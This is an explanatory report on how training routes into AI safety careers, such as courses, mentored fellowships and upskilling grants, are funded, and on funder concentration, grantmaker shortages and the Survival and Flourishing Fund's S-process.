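# How Training for AI Safety Careers Is Funded

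## The routes into AI safety work and who pays for them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research on the systems and policy on how companies and governments build and use them. Most people who enter the field from outside pass through a short course, a mentored fellowship or a few months of study on a stipend, which is money from a programme or funder to cover living costs during study or research. These routes make up the field's training pipeline. Philanthropists pay for much of it and newcomers for very little. Most of the funders in this report grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

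The money has grown quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work of every kind in 2017, while in 2025 one funder alone gave more than $400 million. That funder was Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. (It is also the main donor to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.)

### Courses and technical training

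The usual first step is a reading course. *AGI Strategy*, run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, is free, requires no particular background, and takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In each of the five sessions, participants read and write for three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator. BlueDot says it has trained 12,000 people. It also runs *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course in the same format for people who already know something about machine learning.

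ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks. It teaches practical skills for safety research that people do not get from reading alone. Participants build and train a small language model, study its internal workings, learn reinforcement learning (training by reward) and write tests of model behaviour, then spend the last week on a research project. ARENA planned for about 30 people in its ninth round, which ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026. It pays no stipend but covers travel, visas, housing and meals. ARENA publishes its whole curriculum, so people who do not get a place can work through the exercises on their own.

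### Mentored fellowships

In a mentored fellowship the newcomer works on a research project under an established researcher. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls programmes of this kind the most common route from outside the field into a research role. They differ a good deal in what they ask of people and what they pay:

- **MATS** lasts 12 weeks, full-time, mainly in Berkeley and London. For summer 2027 MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, with free housing, food and travel on top.
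- **Pivotal** lasts nine weeks, full-time, in London. In its summer 2026 round Pivotal paid £6,000, or £8,000 to senior fellows, and added travel, weekday meals and £2,000 towards housing for people from outside the city. A cohort has about 25 fellows, and strong projects can get up to six more months of funding.
- **SPAR**, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* asks for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects. As of 2025 SPAR paid neither mentors nor participants, though it covered computing costs for some projects.
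- **AI Safety Camp** is also remote and lasts three months. Its eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, put participants into teams on projects the organisers had already approved. When AI Safety Camp invited people to lead those projects, it had no money for stipends.

These programmes differ widely in cost. AI Safety Camp asked donors for $126,000 to run its twelfth edition at a basic level, slightly less than MATS budgets for three fellows' stipends and computing. The cheap programmes suit people who are also working or studying for a degree. Few people without savings could work full-time for 12 weeks unpaid, so the stipend partly determines who can join the intensive programmes.

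Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that the selective full-time programmes admit around 3–10% of applicants and the part-time remote ones closer to 20%.

Few people go through these stages in order. ARENA lists MATS and Pivotal among the places its alumni go next, but MATS does not require applicants to have completed ARENA, and it says it routinely admits people who have applied many times before. Some SPAR participants go straight into jobs.

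### Independent study

People can also skip the programmes and apply for an upskilling grant, which pays an individual for some months of study, usually of machine learning, before they look for a job or a fellowship. The Long-Term Future Fund was one source of these grants for years, until EA Funds, which ran it, closed it in August 2026. By then it had made more than 820 grants, for upskilling and many other purposes, worth a total of just under $35 million. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, still takes applications from individuals, but its managers are more interested in people starting something new, because they think the field already has plenty of infrastructure for training people and too little for founding organisations.

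Coefficient Giving also ran a scheme for individuals, which paid for graduate school, internships and independent study, according to the July 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. In September 2026 Coefficient handed the scheme to BlueDot, so an organisation that introduces thousands of people to the field now also decides which applicants get money to move into it. The November 2026 edition reports that BlueDot's career transition grants generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, and that decisions take 12 days on average. By 1 November BlueDot had made 95 grants totalling $5.65 million, or about $59,000 each.

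### Who chooses the entrants

Funders pay for AI safety training in two ways. They give programme grants to organisations that run courses or fellowships, which pick the participants, or they pick individuals themselves and give them grants directly.

Mentors often choose who is trained under a programme grant. MATS first screens applicants with written answers and tests. Mentors then interview applicants and rank those they would like to work with, applicants rank the mentors' research streams, and a matching process turns both sets of rankings into offers. Pivotal used to select fellows before finding them mentors, but in 2025 it began having people apply to particular mentors. SPAR's mentors choose from their own applicants, and AI Safety Camp's project leads choose their own teams. ARENA has no mentors of this kind and selects participants through a form, a coding test and an interview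 with its staff.

This helps because a working researcher is well placed to judge whether someone can do the research. It also means most newcomers start on a project that someone senior has already decided is worth doing. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, written after months of mostly unsuccessful applications, Garg calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". A newcomer with an unusual idea may do better leading a project at AI Safety Camp or asking a funder directly.

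Individual grants are decided by a grantmaker, who finds, assesses and recommends grants on behalf of a donor. Grantmakers read the proposal and often talk to people who have worked with the applicant, which takes time that large funders are short of. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, who expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Doing so through grants the size of BlueDot's would mean assessing about 500 people, while a few programme grants would distribute the same sum. EA Funds similarly says that at the scale of established funders, "evaluating smaller grants or replying within weeks is rarely practical".

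A funder that lets a programme choose its own participants still decides which programmes exist and how big they get. Sometimes it also looks for new ones to fund. This is called active grantmaking, in which a funder searches for founders and projects itself instead of judging the applications that arrive. For example, Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at what is now Coefficient Giving, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, branch out from research and start a fellowship. The institute had already considered the idea, but according to 80,000 Hours, Hazell's advice and the grant that came with it were decisive.

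BlueDot's new role makes the two methods harder to tell apart. Coefficient gave BlueDot a grant to support the transferred scheme, so the money still comes from the same donor, but BlueDot's staff now choose which individuals receive it.

### The funders and their shares

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors on which grants to make. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has no application process for AI safety funding. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, mostly for work in Europe and Asia.

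The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. It combines the judgements of several evaluators using a method called the S-process. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses a similar method for a wider group of donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academic research. The GTR AI Safety Fund gives money from the German investor Jan Beckers to individuals and young organisations. Manifund, which compiles the bulletin, also runs a website where people post proposals publicly and donors choose which to fund.

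The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Many are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
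| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (2025), Transformative AI Fund (2026) | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Sum of the rows** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient's share is about 72% (409/566) for 2025 and about 54% (1,000/1,852) for 2026. This is a high degree of funder concentration, meaning that the field depends on one or a few donors. This dependence is dangerous because a large funder can collapse, as the FTX Future Fund did in November 2022.

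Coefficient's 2025 share is probably a little too high. Of its $409 million, $85 million came through a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and some of that may have had nothing to do with AI. Excluding the whole $85 million lowers the share to about 67%. The list also has no 2025 entry for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Even allowing for both, Coefficient supplied roughly two-thirds or more of the listed money.

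The apparent fall in Coefficient's share to 54% is less certain, because the 2026 column consists largely of plans. Coefficient's $1 billion is an allocation to catastrophic risks, a somewhat wider category than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing this year and everyone else met their figures, Coefficient's share would be about 62%. Counting funders rather than donors also understates the concentration. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 money, and adding that to Coefficient's total brings the share to about 56%.

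The figures cover all AI safety work, from laboratory research to lobbying, and Manifund does not separate out training, so Coefficient's share of the money for courses and fellowships could be higher or lower than its share of the whole. Some money appears twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants of its own. Coefficient's 2025 total excludes grants it keeps private, and the table excludes spending by companies and governments.

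### Companies and governments

That last omission matters for training because AI companies now run fellowships too. The developer Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, while MATS pays $1,600 a week. Anthropic's programme is also harder to enter than the philanthropic ones. Larkin cites an estimate that it accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications. Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time, so the company is recruiting as well as training. It has since added a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

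Manifund's bulletin lists governments as funders of research. AI Forge, a programme of the US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers American universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Such an award helps newcomers only if a university team hires them. But governments benefit from the training pipeline as employers. When they set up AI safety institutes, they needed people with technical and policy experience, and 80,000 Hours says many of those they hired had first gained it in grant-funded fellowships and research programmes.

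## Open Philanthropy's grants to training programmes and its influence on who enters

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded many of the programmes a newcomer to AI safety is likely to come across. Its staff investigated programmes and recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, usually paid them. People who worry about reliance on a few funders suspect that these grants determine which programmes exist and what kind of person enters the field.

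### Grants to MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact

MATS started as a side project by students connected to a Stanford group on existential risk. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, on how it began. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and the first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people.

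Open Philanthropy's later grants for MATS mostly paid for particular cohorts. It gave $1,240,840 for the fourth, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*, plus a separate grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. It later gave another $2,641,368 through the same charity. In June 2024 it gave $3,382,029 for the sixth and seventh cohorts, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.

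ARENA's grants grew faster. Open Philanthropy gave the programme £100,000 in an early grant. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists a grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) in January 2025, up from £245,895 in the July 2024 grant of the same name.

BlueDot Impact got the largest sum. It received a two-year grant of $2,468,511 in August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. The next grant, which Good Ventures lists as general support, was $25,649,888 over three years. This raised BlueDot's income from this donor from about $1.2 million a year to about $8.5 million. General support leaves BlueDot free to decide how to spend the money. Coefficient's grant for the career-transition scheme was in addition to these two.

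Open Philanthropy also funded other programmes. It gave $2,344,072 for the 2025 fellowships at the Cambridge programme ERA, $189,350 to SPAR and $6.6 million to 80,000 Hours. Good Ventures lists about $955,000 over two years for ML4Good's bootcamps. So someone could read careers advice, take a course, attend a bootcamp and finish a fellowship that were all partly funded by the same donor.

### What a place costs

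If MATS's sixth and seventh cohorts each had 100 fellows, about the size Berger gives for recent cohorts, the June 2024 grants came to about $17,000 per fellow ($3,382,029/200).

That can't be the full cost. In its ten-week autumn 2026 round, MATS offered each fellow about $30,000 in stipend and computing alone.

Some of the missing money was in other grants. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists $2,381,609 in May 2024 for the same two cohorts, paid to a charity that was then helping to run MATS. It is unclear whether the June grants added to this money or replaced it. If they added to it, Open Philanthropy gave about $29,000 per fellow. It also gave $2,321,550 for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort alone, or roughly $23,000 more per fellow. Each winter place therefore cost Open Philanthropy between about $40,000 and $52,000.

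Even this leaves out other donors' money, the time of mentors who already work for companies and research groups, and any money fellows received after the programme ended, which can be a large sum. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* lists $709,567 in October 2024 for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research, or at least about $71,000 each.

BlueDot's career-transition grants average about $59,000, so paying individuals directly isn't obviously cheaper than paying for a fellowship place. A fellowship comes with a mentor and colleagues, but a grant may support someone for longer.

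A donor who wants more people in the field also needs to know what each *additional* person costs. If, for illustration, a place costs $50,000 and 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety, each person who enters the field costs $62,500. If half of them would have entered anyway, each additional person costs $125,000, and if nine in ten would have, $625,000. The cost therefore depends mostly on the share who would have entered anyway, which nobody has measured.

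### What happens to fellows afterwards

According to Berger, MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This is the best-known outcome figure for any of these programmes, but both MATS and the grantmakers who repeat it have an interest in a high number.

The bigger difficulty is that MATS admits 4–7% of applicants and selects them partly for their ability to do safety research. Many of them would probably have found another way into the field, especially now that there are other fellowships. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how much MATS changed anyone's career.

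A better test would compare the lowest-ranked applicants MATS admitted with the highest-ranked ones it rejected, since the two groups should be similar. But rejected applicants often apply again or join another programme, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds over the alternatives and could understate what training in general achieves.

Researchers have started to collect the necessary data. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of a dataset of about 600 fellows, lists retention after one, two and three years among its unanswered questions. It suggests that most of these questions would make straightforward projects, but it has no method yet for estimating what fellows would have done without the fellowship.

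Hazell instead defends the grants by arguing that small, speculative ones have created organisations that now matter a great deal. MATS, for example, could easily have closed without early money when it had five fellows and no permanent staff, so the 2019 grant may well be the reason it exists. But Coefficient picked out MATS afterwards as a success from among hundreds of grants, and Hazell, who worked there for two and a half years, says many of the other successes are too sensitive to describe. A fair assessment would also need to include the failures.

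### Who the grantmakers are

Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it, but the group is clearly small.

AI safety grantmakers also have similar backgrounds. In 2025 a critic who had run an AI policy group reviewed the LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies of those at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The critic found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation. One person had spent a decade as a chief development officer, which is mostly a fundraising job. Three had worked for a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held charity jobs that seemed unrelated to grantmaking.

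Profiles can omit jobs, and the critic already believed that these funders neglect political advocacy. But the pattern is strong enough that a few missing jobs wouldn't change it much.

The critic mainly objects that these grantmakers judge applications informally. Unlike most fields, AI governance gives them very little feedback on their results, so they can't easily learn which of their instincts are good. They may then drift towards people and projects they already feel comfortable with. The critic proposes that funders publish a written scoring sheet before taking applications. US homelessness programmes use such sheets. A rehousing project might earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they wrote down why.

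This would probably be easier for training than for policy research, because a funder can at least count the alumni who get jobs. But points for alumni employment would reward programmes for admitting people who would have got those jobs anyway. To widen entry, a scoring sheet would have to include something else, such as the number of participants with no earlier contact with the field.

Coefficient's technical team has a stream inside MATS in which fellows do grantmaking work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists participation in earlier mentorship programmes among the backgrounds the team looks for, although this matters less for generalists. Someone who has already been through a programme that Coefficient funds therefore has a better chance of helping to choose the next grants.

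### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient's staff think their own shortage of grantmakers is the more urgent problem. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. His team has moved towards active grantmaking, which takes much more staff time per dollar than judging applications. He also partly answered the charge of insularity by saying that much of the team's success in starting new organisations came from finding founders outside its immediate networks. He gave no count, and founders are a small and unusual group of entrants, but this is some evidence that more staff would search more widely.

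The writer Scott Alexander was unconvinced. He had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed around six years' experience. If so, he argued, posts like Muehlhauser's would lead thousands of capable people to work on applications that had no chance. Alexander also named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million, and asked why they weren't fully funded if Coefficient had money it couldn't spend.

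Alexander pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has sometimes hired him as a temporary evaluator. Its evaluators work for a month or two and direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that either this works, and Coefficient could do it too, or it does harm and the fund should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues his team had hired early in their careers. Another commenter, Jenna Parr, said all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Hazell agreed that grantmakers needn't be senior, but said experienced people are scarcer because somebody has to manage the new ones.

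On the five organisations, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money:

- It may want a wider mix of donors, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- Its extra spending may do some good but fall below Coefficient's funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it will make a grant.
- It may have found room to grow soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every group every few months.
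- It may be waiting for staff to look at its renewal.

Julia Wise, another commenter, added that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. A funding gap therefore doesn't prove that Coefficient has misjudged a group. Alexander still has a decent argument, though, since two of the four reasons concern staff time, and a quicker, rougher review would ease both. Muehlhauser answered that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and finding founders, which a temporary evaluator can't do in a month. He also suspected that grantmakers with more time would have turned down some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices.

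Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and expected that one grantmaker could handle more. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the 1,400 was probably too low and that the number of people who could work in the field if funded was more relevant. This is a fair point about active grantmaking, but nobody knows how many such people there are, so the claim of a shortage is hard to test.

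The shortage probably affects who gets money. Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient also closed an open call for AI governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking. Applicants unknown to grantmakers seem likely to lose most, since familiar groups are quicker to assess. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving partly restored open applications with *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found AI safety initiatives.

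### Topics and methods

Mentors choose most fellowship projects, so fellowships could narrow the field even if they admitted a wide range of people. Garg has collected the projects offered at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled them by research theme. Lists like these can show what senior researchers want newcomers to work on, but not what the newcomers would have chosen or who decided not to apply.

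In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments on how people come to rely on chatbots. Researchers in every discipline valued this work more than they practised it. Those who study AI's social effects preferred it to automated methods more strongly than technical researchers did, and they collaborated more with other disciplines.

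Bo and colleagues also write that AI safety fellowships reflect the field's "methodological insularity", but this is a remark in their discussion, and their survey didn't compare fellowships. Their interviews do suggest how insularity might be passed on. Several people described supervisors or institutions that discouraged or didn't value human studies, and one doctoral student planned to slip such questions into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. But these accounts are mostly about universities, and most of the study's participants came from one conference, with few from industry.

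Limits on money and time could produce the same result even if nobody disapproved of human studies. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000. A ten-week fellowship with a generous computing budget suits computational work much better. It leaves little time to get ethics approval and recruit participants, so a funder that wanted more human studies would probably have to pay for longer fellowships.

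An older criticism concerns the field's culture. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that overlapping communities, rooted in effective altruism and related ideas, sustain AI safety through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They said that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. This plausibly describes how people with similar assumptions find one another, but it doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the ideas.

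There is also evidence that fields can become inward-looking without Open Philanthropy's funding. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Among safety researchers, 74% of collaborations were with safety specialists, and among ethics researchers, 68% were with ethics specialists. Open Philanthropy was never the main funder of AI ethics, so its grants can't fully explain this kind of separation.

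A match between a donor's interests and a field's topics also doesn't show which came first. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years.

### Areas the donor left

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy had been funding, the most direct example of a donor's preferences affecting how people enter the field. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described the resulting gaps as opportunities for other donors. They included outreach to high-school students and the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning through which many early AI safety researchers found the field. Right-leaning US think tanks and work on whether digital minds could be sentient also lost support.

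Funding for any of this work could stop without Open Philanthropy's grantmakers changing their minds about it. Hazell says that grantmakers sometimes can't fund things they think are good because the donor has firm preferences against them. He rarely found this a problem himself, but knows others who did.

School outreach and the rationality community both reach people before any fellowship selects them, so cutting their funding could change who hears about AI safety. The size of the effect is unknown. Other donors may have filled some of the gaps, and people who miss one route can find another, including some that philanthropists don't fund, such as Anthropic's fellowship, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Measuring the effect would require data on how newcomers first heard of the field, before and after 2024, including those who never joined a programme.

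## Stipends and small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Someone who wants to study alone, or whose idea no mentor shares, needs a funder that will consider small applications from strangers. The Long-Term Future Fund was one from 2017 until August 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives larger sums to organisations, a few of which train newcomers. Its method lets a single enthusiastic evaluator get a programme funded.

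### How the Long-Term Future Fund chose people

Anyone could donate to the Long-Term Future Fund, but much of its money came from a few large donors. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), one of the payout reports in which the fund's managers explained their grants. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) notes that the fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Applicants who approached both the fund and one of these donors were therefore not getting a fully independent second opinion.

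The two organisations began to separate in 2023. Bergal announced that she would step down, and Open Philanthropy offered two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave, up to $3.5 million, while the fund looked for other funding.

Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund could ask for living costs, tuition, computing or the expenses of a small project, usually between $5,000 and $200,000. In mid-2023 the fund had nine managers, including five guest managers. One manager investigated each application, and the group voted on contested ones. They leaned towards funding a project if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, thought the fund was more likely to find the rare grant that does a great deal of good by relying on one manager's excitement than by relying on consensus.

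Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, reporting on May 2023 to March 2024, describe a grant that fund managers approved by vote despite disagreeing about it. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people new to AI safety, received $99,330. The manager who investigated the grant strongly supported it, but two others who looked closely weren't convinced that it met the funding bar. Some managers worried that newcomers who first encountered the field through these websites would come away unimpressed.

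Oliver Habryka, another manager, had a rule of thumb that stipends should be 30% below what the person could earn in industry. He wanted to pay enough that good researchers wouldn't all leave for companies, but not so much that the fund attracted people who mainly wanted money with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own insurance, taxes and administration. On this basis he recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, who had received three grants of about $30,000 each since 2020.

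### What some of the stipends bought

Most grants to newcomers were much smaller than Turner's. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards nine months of a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, where he had started and led a student AI safety group. Some managers doubted his proposed research, but they didn't think this mattered much for a grant meant to build skills. They compared him with the MATS graduates they were only just willing to fund, and judged him better than the median graduate at finding his own direction. They also thought a degree was less risky for him personally than independent research, because universities provide more social support. But he would probably get less mentorship in AI safety.

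Mukobi later reported that the money let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He published several papers, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished early enough not to need the whole grant. This suggests that the grant mainly gave more time to someone already well on his way into the field.

The fund supported Logan Smith for longer, paying him $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000 in total. He and his collaborators used sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar research around the same time, and Zhang believed that it later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. Zhang considered both groups' work among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly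 disagreed, arguing that only Anthropic's version gave enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang said he lacked the expertise to settle the disagreement.

The fund could also make very small grants. Joshua Clymer had worked on outreach but never done a technical safety project when the fund gave him $1,500 to rent computing power. He published a benchmark and found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't naturally do so on hard ones.

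Zhang chose these cases because he found them interesting, so they're probably better than average. Thirteen grantees, who received about $530,000 in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants at all.

### Less money, more applicants and a higher bar

The table combines three payout reports. The earliest is *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. A desk rejection is an application turned down at first reading.

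| Period | Paid out | Grants | Average grant | Paid per month | Accepted, without desk rejections | Accepted, with them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aug–Dec 2021 | $2.08m | 34 | $61,000 | $416,000 | 54% | not given |
| Jan 2022–Apr 2023 | $12.16m | 327 | $37,000 | $760,000 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023–Mar 2024 | $5.36m | 141 | $38,000 | $488,000 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

Between the last two periods, the fund's monthly spending fell by 36%, mainly because it made about 13 grants a month instead of 20. The average grant size barely changed.

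The fund also had more applications to consider. The acceptance rates imply that its managers fully considered about 41 applications a month in the earlier period and 61 in the later one. If they had kept accepting 20 a month, the acceptance rate would still have fallen to about 33%. If applications had stayed at 41 a month, the drop in acceptances would have lowered it to about 35%.

The effects of less money and more applicants on the acceptance rate are hard to separate because both can raise the funding bar. A fund has to raise its bar when donations fall, and also when more good applications compete for the same money. If the extra applicants were weaker on average, the acceptance rate would have fallen even with no change in the bar. Managers also desk-rejected a slightly smaller share of applications in the later period (19%, down from about 25%), so more weak applications may have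 reached full consideration.

Separating these causes would require the managers' scores for every application, month by month. Bergal made one such comparison and found that, if the scores were consistent, the bar the fund adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. That would lower a 50% acceptance rate to roughly 36%. The bar then rose several more times, as the fund ran short of cash and held back some grants it would otherwise have made. It peaked around September 2023 and was back near its early 2023 level by spring 2024. A higher bar probably explains much of the fall, but we can't tell from this how much donors or applicants contributed to raising the bar.

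By July 2026 the fund was in transition and had not published a payout report for a long time, so outsiders did not know its recent acceptance rate.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the S-process

Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, relies on other people to evaluate applications. The fund calls them Recommenders, and the "S" in S-process stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its 2026 call for applications describe a process that works roughly like this:

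1. An organisation applies, and its application also counts as a request for a speculation grant, a smaller sum that it can receive before the main decisions. Winning one guarantees the application a place in the round.
2. Each Recommender enters a marginal utility function for each application they assess. This is a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do.
3. The Recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
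4. Tallinn enters curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct a further dollar.
5. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money and turns the curves into proposed grants.
6. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose a Recommender thinks that a training camp would close without $50,000, but that another $100,000 would only pay for a nicer venue. Her curve for the camp starts high and drops sharply at $50,000. Her share of the money goes to the camp up to that point, then to other applications. She doesn't have to persuade the other Recommenders, as long as Tallinn trusts her with enough money.

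In 2025, six Recommenders worked in the main track, three in the Fairness track and three in the Freedom track. The fund created an artificial thirteenth Recommender by averaging the curves of these twelve. The process recommended $34.33 million, including about $29 million for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Five of the recipients train or develop people for the field: MATS; AI Safety Camp; PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship drawing on the study of biological and social systems; ILINA, an African research programme; and Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. The table shows which evaluators supported them and the amounts in thousands of dollars. The totals include matching pledges, which depend on the recipient raising money from other donors.

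| Programme | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all | Total | Matching pledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 | 994 |
| ILINA | 203 | 0 | 79 | 87 | 369 | 0 |
| MATS | 289 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 289 | 0 |
| AI Safety Camp | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 110 |
| Catalyze Impact | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 |

These grants come to $1.95 million, or about 6% of the round. More than half of that depended on money from other donors. PIBBSS was guaranteed only $20,000 of its $1 million and had to raise money elsewhere to receive the rest.

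AI Safety Camp divided the evaluators. All its money came from the three-person Freedom track, while the main track and the averaged Recommender gave it nothing. A fund that required a majority would probably have turned the camp down. But some evaluators may have given it nothing only because they never looked closely. Recommenders have to skim every application, but some applications get a proper investigation from only one of them.

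The camp's $200,000 included a matching pledge. Without the pledge, it had $90,000, less than the $126,000 it later asked for to run one edition at a basic level.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software. Lightcone's platform, Lightcone Commons, adapts the S-process for any donor who gives roughly $100,000 or more a year. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund and say how much they would give each before moving to the next. Donors can also rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and let them choose projects.

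When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round. If donors giving $9 million and $3 million both back a $120,000 project, they pay $90,000 and $30,000. If the larger donor wants the project to get only $80,000, they split that amount $60,000 to $20,000, and the smaller donor pays the remaining $40,000 alone. This is meant to fix a common problem in philanthropy, where each donor would rather wait for someone else to pay.

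Donors also pay a 5% fee, which would be $6,000 on that project. Evaluators get two-fifths of the fee and the platform keeps the rest. Evaluators therefore earn more when they direct more money, whether or not the grants turn out well. However, donors can stop relying on evaluators whose choices disappoint them.

Lightcone Commons changes several parts of the older process. There are no separate tracks, and applicants don't need a speculation grant to get equal consideration. Evaluators can stick to subjects they know and don't have to attend meetings. No donor or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make.

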